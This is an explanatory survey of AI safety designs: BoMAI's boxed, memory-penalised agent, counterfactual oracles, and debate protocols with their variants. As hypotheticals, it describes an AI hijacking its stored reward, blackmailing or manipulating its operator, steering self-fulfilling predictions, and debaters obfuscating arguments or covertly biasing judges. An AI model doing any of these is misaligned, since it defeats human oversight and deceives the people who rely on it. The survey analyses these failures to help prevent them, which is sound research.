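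BoMAI's closest relative is Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical learner that considers every computable explanation of its experience and plans for high reward over the long run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* argues that AIXI would probably come to believe, correctly, that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. It would then hijack its reward if it could, because a causal path runs from its actions, through the outside world, to a reward it plans for.

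### Learning from a mentor

The diagram shows how BoMAI's rewards actually arise, but BoMAI chooses its actions using a world-model, a program that predicts what it will observe and how much reward it will get. BoMAI starts without accurate beliefs and has to acquire them. If it wrongly believed it could gain from events outside, it would act on that belief.

It does so partly by watching a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. In some episodes the mentor chooses all the actions and the system observes the results. The chance that the mentor takes over episode $i$ is

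$$p_i = \min\{1, \eta \, G_i\},$$

where $G_i$ is the amount of information the system expects to gain from such an episode and $\eta$ is a positive constant. Cohen uses a person because thorough automatic exploration would be dangerous. A learner that wanted to test every possibility would have to try killing everyone in case that turned out to earn a high reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the system relies on its mentor less and less. If the probability in episode $i$ were $1/i$, for example, the mentor would work an average of about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and about 14 of the first million. They also prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, to within any margin, however small, and on this basis they call it human-level. They conjecture that it will do far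 better, because it draws the best possible conclusions from its observations and people do not.

### Rewards stored in a computer

A system can predict everything it has seen and still be wrong about where its reward comes from. The operator enters every reward for the episode before the door opens, but the computer stores those rewards in memory, which someone could change later.

Suppose one world-model treats the reward as the number the operator enters, and another treats it as the number the computer ends up storing. If nobody has ever altered the memory, the two models have made identical predictions in every episode so far. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the system tricked the operator into starting a process, after leaving, that eventually changed the stored number. The first model predicts that the trick would gain nothing, while the second predicts that it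 could earn the maximum reward of 10.

More ordinary experience will not distinguish the two models, since both fit it equally well. Only seeing the result of tampering would distinguish them, and tampering is what the hospital wants to avoid. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a causal diagram with good properties does not guarantee a system that behaves well.

### A penalty on memory

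The proposed solution is to make the system favour the harmless model from the start. BoMAI gives every world-model an initial weight, called its prior, then adjusts that weight according to how well the model predicts. At the beginning of each episode, it picks the model with the highest weight and plans using only that model.

Each world-model is a program that works in two phases. During an episode the program has to produce observations and rewards, and it can use only $\ell$ cells of memory. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but cannot produce any output. Other things being equal, its prior is proportional to

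$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

so each extra cell multiplies the weight by $\beta$.

During an episode, the entered-number model only has to represent the room: the text on the screen, the operator's state of mind and the numbers the operator is likely to enter. It can treat the rest of the world as frozen and update it after the door opens, when memory is no longer limited. The stored-number model has to output the episode's rewards during the episode, but it represents those rewards as depending on what happens outside afterwards. It therefore has to compute the later events in advance, using the limited memory available during the episode.

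Suppose modelling the room takes 1,000 cells and the outside events take another 20. The stored-number model then starts with about a millionth of the other model's weight if $\beta$ is 1/2, and $10^{-20}$ of it if $\beta$ is 1/10. Ordinary experience favours neither model, so this ratio does not change.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the later version, tightens the penalty by replacing $\ell$ with $\ell + \log_2 S$, where $S$ is the number of internal states in a program. The added term is needed because a program can hold information in its internal states as well as in its memory cells, and doubling the number of states increases its capacity as much as adding one cell.

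A harsh penalty also slows learning. Suppose an accurate model of the room needs 1,000 cells and a crude one needs 900. With $\beta$ at 1/10, the crude model starts with $10^{100}$ times the accurate model's weight. If the accurate model gives each observation twice the probability that the crude one does, it needs about 332 observations to catch up. A realistic model of a human operator would take far more than 1,000 cells, so the system might plan with poor models for a long time.

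### The Space Requirements Assumption

In the example, the harmful model needs more memory by stipulation. Cohen and colleagues have to assume that this holds in general. They call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode correspond to something real that does not depend on outside events caused by the system's actions in that episode. The entered-number model is benign and the stored-number model is not. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every sufficiently accurate world-model that is not benign uses more space than a perfectly accurate world-model.

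The intuition behind the assumption is that any accurate model has to cover the room, so a model that also covers some outside events must be larger. This could fail if a harmful model saved memory by modeling the room less accurately and used that memory to model the outside world. The definition of accuracy leaves little scope for this, because it limits the total discrepancy between the model's predictions and the truth over the whole future. Still, nobody has derived the assumption from anything simpler.

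Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public leaderboard of learning programs for simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that had performed above the median and compared the width of its largest layer with the number of quantities needed to describe the task's state. The widths were 20 and 8 for the two simplest tasks, which have two and three quantities, and 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24. This supports the rough idea that larger environments take more memory to model. However, these tasks are unrelated, while the assumption concerns a small environment and a larger one that contains it. Cohen and colleagues found no data on that case and present the result only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption.

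### What the theorem proves

Given these assumptions, the Eventual Benignity theorem can be stated as

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode on, every model BoMAI plans with is benign}) = 1.$$

The proof combines three facts. With probability 1, the model that BoMAI plans with eventually becomes, and remains, as accurate as one likes. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, an accurate model that is not benign takes more space than the truth. If $\beta$ is small enough, BoMAI very likely reaches an episode after which it never plans with a model that takes more space than the truth. Once all three hold, the model BoMAI plans with must be benign.

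The theorem does not specify the episode at which this happens, limit what the system might do before then, or give a value of $\beta$ for the hospital to use. For any particular value, there may still be some chance that the system keeps returning to harmful models. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers. That environment includes the whole world, so BoMAI would have to simulate the world many times, and nobody could run it as it stands.

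For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the system would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, which the mentor could demonstrate repeatedly. The system would take much longer to learn enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to form an elaborate plan there. They therefore expect it to learn that such plans are useless before it can make them. This is plausible for a learner that starts with no knowledge, but much less so for current language models. They learn a great deal about the world from text before they are trained on a particular task, so they would enter the room already able to make plans about the outside.

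In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, argued that safety in the limit is fairly easy to prove, provided that nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way. Whenever a false model leads the system to do something the true model would not recommend, the two models make different predictions and the false one loses weight, so this can happen only a limited number of times. Christiano concluded that Cohen was aiming at something stronger than the theorem establishes. Cohen answered that he had looked for a proof in which the system rejects the harmful models without first having to test them by behaving dangerously.

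Cohen and Christiano were discussing an earlier version of BoMAI with a different penalty, but their arguments also apply to the later one. The memory penalty works from the first episode, without an accident having to happen first, which favours Cohen. But Christiano is right that the theorem itself would also hold for a system that did something catastrophic in episode 3 and behaved well afterwards.

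Christiano also questioned whether BoMAI would be useful enough to justify the computation it needs. BoMAI plans by comparing every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With only two choices at each step, there are 1,024 sequences in 10 steps and about $10^{30}$ in 100. He would sooner bet on that many people thinking about the problem. Cohen agreed that a practical version would need a shortcut, and that researchers would have to check that the shortcut did not undo the safety result. Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, an exhaustive method of choosing moves in a game. Nobody can run minimax in full on chess or Go, but it came before the programs that now play those games better than any human, and they hope that practical AI systems can likewise adopt BoMAI's room and short horizon.

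### Blackmail

A system that is indifferent to the outside world might use that indifference to threaten its operator. BoMAI could tell the operator that something terrible will happen outside unless it receives full reward. Once it had received the reward, it would have no reason of its own to prevent the harm.

Cohen and colleagues take the possibility of BoMAI threatening its operator more seriously than ordinary deception, but do not think it extremely dangerous. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, knowingly or not. A threatened operator can therefore defeat the threat by leaving and not acting on anything they learned inside. Cohen and colleagues also argue that a threat to destroy humanity is probably not the most believable one BoMAI could make.

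The reply holds for danger to the world, but doing nothing may mean giving up useful work. An operator who leaves with a forty-page cancer proposal may not know which part would cause the damage, and would have to discard all of it to be sure of preventing harm. The operator also has to stay calm behind a locked door. One who panics and enters a row of 1s has given the system what it was optimizing for, even if no harm follows outside.

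### Scoring answers against the outside world

So far BoMAI's reward has come from the operator's opinion, which favours convincing answers over correct ones. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a variant that tries to use the outside world as a check without giving the system a reason to interfere with it. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability that it will happen. The system aims to make this prediction as accurate as possible. If the event happens, the score is the natural logarithm of the operator's probability, so raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the score from about −0.69 to −0.11.

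Someone outside later records what happened, and the system learns to predict these records as if its own actions could not change them. It therefore has no incentive to make an event come true. Cohen thought of a similar scheme before he designed BoMAI, but noticed a weakness in it. When asked how to cure cancer, the system might instead lecture the operator on economics if the operator's predictions were worst in that area. Choosing events related to the question would make this less likely.

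*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), published two years before BoMAI, reaches a similar result with a simple lottery. It assumes the worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence with at least one possible answer that would lead to its release. If its developers shut it down before anyone read its answer, the oracle would gain nothing from manipulating the reader, but it would also have no reason to answer correctly. The paper's counterfactual oracle is therefore rewarded only when the lottery leaves its answer unread.

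Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance of what they call an erasure. If an erasure occurs, people never see the answer. An automatic system waits to find out what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets its best expected score by reporting its true expectation. The oracle does not know whether an erasure will occur, so it answers as if one will. It reports what it expects to happen in a world where nobody reads the report.

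*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the same lottery as a coin toss that removes one arrow or another from a causal diagram. When people read the answer, the reward is always 0, so no arrow leads to it. When the answer earns a reward, nobody has read it, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. Either way, the oracle cannot raise its reward by changing the world through its readers.

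### A self-fulfilling prediction

Suppose the hospital asks an oracle how likely it is to run out of surgical masks this month. If the staff hear nothing, the chance is 10%. If they read that a shortage is certain, they hoard masks and cause one. If they read that the chance is 10%, they carry on as usual and the chance stays at 10%. Let $F$ be 1 if the masks run out and 0 if they don't, and let the oracle's answer $o$ score $1-(F-o)^2$. The counterfactual oracle in the table faces a 1% chance of erasure.

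| Answer | Expected reward if staff always read it | Expected reward for a counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage certain ($o = 1$) | 1.00 | 0.0010 |
| Chance of 10% ($o = 0.1$) | 0.91 | 0.0091 |

The ordinary oracle does best by causing the shortage it predicts. The counterfactual oracle earns no reward for a shortage that its readers cause, and a forecast of certain shortage is usually wrong on the occasions when the oracle is scored, so it reports a 10% chance of a shortage.

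The design also suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about risks want predictions that help them prevent what is predicted. A hospital warned of an 80% chance of a mask shortage would order more masks, making the forecast wrong. An oracle rewarded according to what actually happened might lose reward by giving such a warning, but a counterfactual oracle would not.

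Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network on the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the predictions, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When investors read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6, for example, the company earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for the predictions that nobody read but not for the others, because a prediction that matches the unread profit is too low by 30% of that profit once investors react. To match the real outcome for the company that would have earned 6, an oracle would have to predict 10.5, the only prediction that comes true when investors read it.

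### Questions a counterfactual oracle cannot answer

The counterfactual oracle could not write the hospital's cancer proposal, because an automatic system must be able to score the answer without anyone reading it, and nobody runs the experiments in an unread proposal. In a similar example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, asking whether a medical treatment will work produces useful answers only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure. The hospital could ask about the outcome of a trial it had already decided to run, but could not ask for an idea that would lead to a new trial.

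BoMAI and the counterfactual oracle therefore suit different tasks. BoMAI can attempt anything that a person in the room can grade on the spot, but it has an incentive to impress that person. A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions whose correct answers will become known even if nobody reads its response. Its readers have no influence on its reward, so it has no reason to impress them. It might still gain by corrupting the automatic scorer, though Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it cannot do so. Both designs also assume that the system pursues the reward its developers give it and not some other goal it picked up in training.

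The lottery also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so at an erasure rate of 1%, the hospital would have to ask 100,000 questions to give it 1,000 training examples. The hospital must also do without the answer after each erasure. If it asked a second oracle the same question, the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

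*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version that loses no answers. The erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, and people read every real answer. The system then needs a good model of what would happen if nobody read its answers, but it has no real erasures to learn this from.

For some questions that a counterfactual oracle cannot handle, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest going back to an oracle whose answers people always read but which can only pick from a short list of safe ones. The hospital could ask which of several research projects to fund, then fund both the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This lets the hospital judge the choice by its results rather than by first impressions. But because the reward now depends on events that the answer influences, the oracle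 again has a motive to influence them, and safety again depends on restricting what it can say.

### Predictions that people will act on

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions on more basic grounds. The oracle describes a world where nobody reads its answer, but the person who asked does read it. If the outcome depends on what people believe, the oracle has described the wrong world. In the company experiment, for example, investors read an answer of 6 and then saw a profit of 7.8. Heitzig does not think the oracle's influence needs fixing, because people consult an oracle to act on what they learn.

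Heitzig worries about the oracle's freedom to choose between several predictions that would all come true. Suppose a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply. A prediction of 10% might scare them off and prove correct, while a prediction of 90% might bring in enough money to prove correct too. An oracle that has to name one number is deciding what happens to the company, and the question includes no criterion for that choice. A capable system could learn to choose predictions that lead to outcomes it prefers.

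Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values built by a fixed rule, which starts with what would happen if the oracle said nothing. The rule then adds what would happen if people read that value, then what would happen if they read any selection of the values collected so far, and continues until nothing new appears. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists. However readers narrow the set down, the resulting value is still in it. When the answer has no effect on the outcome, the set contains a single number.

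For simple questions, the result is a range, under a mild condition on how people react. Suppose investors respond to a range as they would to its highest figure. For the company that would have earned 6, successive steps then give 6, 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, approaching 10.5, so the oracle would report a profit between 6 and 10.5. The range is less informative than a single figure would be, and it widens the more strongly investors react to predictions.

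## The case for debate and related schemes

A hospital that has perfectly isolated its AI system still doesn't know whether the system's proposal for treating cancer is right. Limiting the length of answers, locking the room and randomly selecting which answers people read change what the system can do or has reason to do, but they don't help the operator judge the proposal.

Supporters of debate argue that an operator who can't find a subtle flaw may still recognise one when it is pointed out, and that a second AI system as capable as the first is well placed to point it out. The operator then has to settle only the narrow point on which the two systems disagree. The critic also improves along with the system it criticises, while an unaided reader falls further behind with every new model.

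*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company runs, which a person can look up without reading the rest of the program.

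### The rules of the game

In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Because the game is zero-sum, neither debater can gain by helping the other mislead the judge.

Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which copies of one system play against each other. The strongest Go programs learned this way. Each debater starts against a weak opponent and faces a harder one as both improve.

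The game differs from a trial or a school debate in ways that matter for honesty. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so both may give the same answer and neither has to lie. A debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses. A debater also loses by making a single claim that the opponent can refute, even if the rest of the case stands, because otherwise the judge would have to hear out every claim. A debater may say that a question is too hard to answer, but must defend that claim against an opponent who disagrees.

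The debate scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if so, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. Experiments with human and machine judges have so far given mixed results.

### One debate about a cancer drug

In this invented example, the hospital asks which compound to test next, and Alice proposes compound K. Bob can raise any of three objections, and Alice has two possible replies to each. The table shows how the judge would rule on each reply.

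| Bob's objection | Alice's first possible reply | Alice's second possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| K damages the heart | Only at ten times the trial dose (accepted) | Doctors can treat heart damage (rejected) |
| Tumours do not absorb K | Tissue samples show that they do (accepted) | A higher dose would help (rejected) |
| K reacts with a common blood thinner | The trial can exclude those patients (accepted) | Few patients take it (rejected) |

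Alice has a good reply to every objection, so she can defend K whichever one Bob picks. The tree contains ten statements (the proposal, three objections and six replies), and the judge reads three of them.

Suppose the tissue samples show no absorption, so the judge would reject both replies in that row. Bob raises absorption and wins. If Alice can foresee this, she does better to propose a different compound. The judge never hears about the heart or the blood thinner, but can assume that a skilled opponent chose the strongest objection available. If Bob is not skilled enough to notice the absorption problem and complains about the heart instead, that assumption fails and the hospital tests a compound that doesn't work.

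The share of possible exchanges that the judge has to read shrinks quickly as debates get longer. If the debaters have ten options at each of six turns, there are a million possible exchanges, but the judge reads only the six statements actually made.

### How much a weak judge could settle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to work out how difficult a question debate can settle. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 symbols long, a program that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, which is too many to run in practice.

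A judge program $H$ working alone can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. If one AI system offers it solutions, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku. An opponent extends its range further. Alice wins on question $q$ with best play on both sides if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

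The formula means that Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge rules in her favour. It expresses the reasoning about compound K in symbols.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Limiting memory is much less restrictive than limiting time, because a computer with 100 bits of memory can pass through $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$, before it repeats itself. To check such a computation by debate, Alice states what the memory held at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. Alice then states what the memory held at the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. After 100 halvings, they disagree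 about a single step, which the judge can check.

Counting prime numbers works the same way. There are 168 primes below 1,000, of which 95 are below 500. Suppose Alice claims there are 170, with 95 in the lower half and 75 in the upper. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits the 75 into 37 below 750 and 38 above, and Bob disputes the 38, since the true figure is 36. About eight more halvings bring them to a single number that Alice has wrongly counted as prime, such as 899, which is 29 × 31. The judge only has to check a few additions and test whether that one number is prime.

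*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can decide, a judge needs to look at on the order of $\log n$ points in the transcript, where $n$ is the length of the question. This matters because human time is usually the most expensive part. When $n$ is a million, its base-2 logarithm is about 20, though the result leaves out a constant factor.

These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. They infer from it that a weak judge need not limit what the systems can learn.

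### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate even when both know it is there. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, described this problem in 2020 after it arose in debates between people.

The standard example again involves primes. A 600-digit number $x$ is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that $x$ is not prime but does not find its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice nevertheless claims that $x$ is prime. As evidence, she divides the numbers below $x$ into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but not which, and has to pick one to dispute. Alice then splits that range into ten smaller ranges. The process takes about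 600 rounds, and Bob's chance of guessing correctly in all of them is practically zero.

Bob loses under the original rules, although both debaters know he is right. The judge can't refuse to trust all arguments of this kind, because a sound argument with hundreds of difficult steps would look the same to the judge. Alice could easily defend a proposed cancer drug this way, with a long chain of claims about how the molecule folds, binds and breaks down. Bob might have good evidence that the drug fails but be unable to say which claim is wrong.

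### Writing out every step

One remedy is to make Alice write out every step of her argument, as in the protocols of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). Bob looks for a faulty step, and the judge rules on that step alone. If there is one, Bob can always find it, because each step is simple and the number of steps is manageable. Alice could no longer argue that the 600-digit number is prime by ruling out factors, because she would have to write out tests of an impossible number of candidates.

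The honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument gets. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. A lawyer would provide training feedback on a contract of any length by reading a small, fixed number of sentences.

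The newer protocol also deals with a difficulty that Irving and colleagues left open. Many questions involve chance, such as how an epidemic will spread, and a dishonest debater who simulates the epidemic could choose the "random" events so that each looks plausible but the total outcome is absurd. To prevent this, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the protocol uses the fractional part of their sum. As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, so is the result. This version also requires that small errors in the probabilities of individual steps change the final answer only a little.

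The drawback is that this requires a written argument, and a person with enough time must in principle be able to check every line of it. In the software example, the author would have to document how and why each piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. This loses much of debate's appeal, which was that the debaters could go straight to the disputed point and leave the rest unsaid.

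### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the short exchange but changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability Alice claims is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. A person judges the last subclaim directly. If Alice named the direction correctly, Alice receives a reward proportional to the size of Bob's error.

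An argument might need all ten of its subclaims, exactly one of which is false, with neither debater able to tell which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false, which makes the overall claim false without his having to locate the flaw. Alice now has to locate it, because she gains only by finding a subclaim for which 90% is badly wrong. If she picks at random, she will probably choose a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates in the same way at the next level, Bob's error there will be about 1 point.

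Bob can also use the same reply against an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true, Bob can still say that each is 90% likely and that exactly one is false, and Alice can expose only small errors. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend on such small differences. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has $\rho = 10$, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to change. One that rests on a two-thirds majority of studies has $\rho = 4$, no matter how many studies there are.

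The main theorem covers an argument with $d$ levels. If a stable argument exists and Alice knows the answer to every subclaim in it, an honest Alice earns an average reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does. In the other direction, for every strategy Alice might use there is a Bob, with computing power not too far above Alice's, that holds Alice's average reward to about this figure times the share of questions Alice answers correctly. Under the theorem's assumptions, a well-trained Alice must therefore be right on almost all questions, and developers can tell from the average reward whether training has worked. When no stable argument exists, Alice loses even with the right answer, so the hospital goes without a proposal but doesn't receive a false one.

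With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, the guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096, and Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough for a difference that small to count. The work this takes grows with the square of the accuracy required and exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so Alice has to split claims into only a few parts at a time. The first version of the proof, from 2025, also used a faulty definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected.

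### Losing for a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and commits to an answer on each. Bob may object that the conclusion depends too delicately on those answers, and if a calculation confirms this, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks the next subclaim to debate at random, giving more weight to those that matter more. Bob has to understand how the argument fits together but does not need to know which parts are false.

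Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a drug and names 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies support the drug, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, and a random pick finds one of them at least 26% of the time. If Alice names only 50, a single wrong study would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check them all. Alice loses for making a claim that one error could overturn, whether or not the claim is true.

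These chances multiply from level to level. With a 1 in 4 chance at each of five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. About 4,700 debates would catch it 99% of the time, far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion endpoints in a full tree with 99 branches at each of five levels.

Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning it is a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does. The guarantee also holds for each question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees only that errors will be rare on average. The difference matters to, for example, a hospital that asks one very important question. Li and colleagues also expect training to be easier, since Bob's best strategy no longer depends on Alice's.

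They also prove that no protocol can do much better under the usual assumptions. If human judgement is a black box, meaning the debaters can ask a person for a verdict but can't inspect how the person reached it, any protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to check such an argument. Doing better would require knowing something about the structure of human judgement.

| Protocol | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
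|---|---|---|
| Original debate (Irving and colleagues) | Best play gives the right answer to any PSPACE question | Debaters with unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | An honest debater wins with feasible effort, even against an unlimited liar | Alice can write out the full argument in steps that people could check |
| Prover-estimator debate | A well-trained Alice is right on almost all questions | A stable argument exists, with few subclaims per level, and Alice knows the answers |
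| Sensitive debate (Li and colleagues) | Honesty is the best strategy on every question | A stable argument exists, Alice knows the answers, and there is time for many debates |

The protocols suit different kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof is fragile, because one wrong line makes it fail, but an AI system can often write it out in full. A judgement that a drug works may rest on hundreds of studies that nobody could set out line by line, but still hold without several of them. None of the newer protocols offers the hospital a guarantee for a proposal that is both fragile and too long to write out, such as a new treatment that depends on many untested steps in a row. The hospital may have wanted a very capable system for just this sort of proposal.

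### What else the judge learns

Even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, a debater can influence what else the judge comes to believe. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice can prove it in several ways. By choosing evidence that points towards neglected maintenance, Alice can also leave the judge with a view about who is to blame, although the debate was not about blame. In the hospital's case, a debate about whether a drug is safe could leave the judge preferring one manufacturer, even though every statement was true.

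Holland and colleagues measure this effect in the version of doubly-efficient debate that handles chance, where Alice has to report probabilities and Bob can successfully dispute only those that are wrong by more than some margin. Within that margin, a bias of size $\Delta$ barely affects Alice's chance of winning. Over $T$ rounds, the information the bias conveys about an unrelated matter grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until there is nothing left to convey. If the bias is half as large, the debate has to be four times as long to convey the same amount of information.

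Their partial remedy lets Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent reports as well as each one separately. Averaging can reveal a steady bias because random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds. With this rule, an honest Alice defending a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and an Alice whose bias is large enough for the new check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The rule gives the judge more to examine, and the result covers only this form of bias, so the transcript could still contain other hidden information. Anyone who limits the length of a system's answers for safety should therefore count the whole debate transcript the judge reads, not just the one-bit verdict.

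### Whether debaters can learn to be honest

The theorems about protocols show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. Irving and colleagues worried about cycles in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, until one starts lying again and wins.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study learning through debate in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Questions arrive one at a time. For each one, Alice proposes an answer, the debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters start out knowing only a range of standards that the judge might have, and nobody ever tells them the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often Alice's answer is wrong.

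In one example, every standard the judge might hold gives the same answer to almost every question, and the standards differ mainly in which argument for that answer will succeed. Cooperating debaters give the agreed answer and make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters, each playing a strategy that is optimal for its own objective, can be wrong half the time.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating systems. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of being right, which developers can't reward directly when they don't know the right answers. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it because the two could agree on a consistent lie. The example from Lechner and colleagues shows that competition has a drawback, but it doesn't show how to train safely without competition.

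A second result is that debate can be much more sensitive to a judge's mistakes than ordinary online learning is to errors in its feedback. In ordinary online learning, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to about the error rate of the feedback. In debate, on some problems, the best learner makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of $k \times d$ if the judge is wrong $k$ times. In a simpler example, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than 9 mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge is wrong in an average of 100 rounds, they make at least 150. Lechner and colleagues built these examples to be difficult, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the problems a hospital would pose, but they are a reason not to assume that a few bad verdicts will do little harm.

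### Relatives of debate

Iterated amplification is the scheme most closely related to debate, which Irving and colleagues came up with while trying to understand amplification better. In amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions for the system to answer, and there is no opponent. In theory the two schemes have about the same power, because the complexity class PSPACE can be defined either by games between opponents or by problems that split into smaller problems.

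In practice, amplification and debate require people to do different things. To find the best of 1,000 compounds by amplification, someone has to organise the comparisons into a tree about ten levels deep. In a debate, one system names a compound, the other names a better one if there is one, and the judge compares the two. Amplification also depends on people to think of good subquestions, which they may not be able to do on a hard problem, while in debate the systems find the points worth raising. However, amplification can give feedback on each step and doesn't reward a system for beating an opponent.

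Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. A reward model learns to predict how a person would rate a piece of work, and developers use it to train other systems. In the recursive version, the systems trained first help the person rate the next system's work. A hospital might train one assistant to summarise toxicology reports and another to check statistics, then use both when it rates full research proposals. Because the assistants do not compete with each other, the scheme does not depend on evenly matched opponents. But an error in an early assistant can affect the ratings that train every later one.

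In market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, one system predicts what a person will believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second system looks for arguments that would change the prediction, and the person reads them. The goal of training is a prediction that no further argument would change, which is then used as the answer. The second system has no side to defend and may argue against its own earlier points if that changes the prediction. The scheme still relies on people being more likely to reach a true belief after hearing both sides.

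A hospital with only one AI system could still use consultancy, in which the system argues for an answer and replies to a person's questions. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such questioning justifies accepting a claim. In their procedure, the person requests details and checks them, accepts the claim after enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. Unlike most theory about debate, their analysis allows for people making mistakes when they check.

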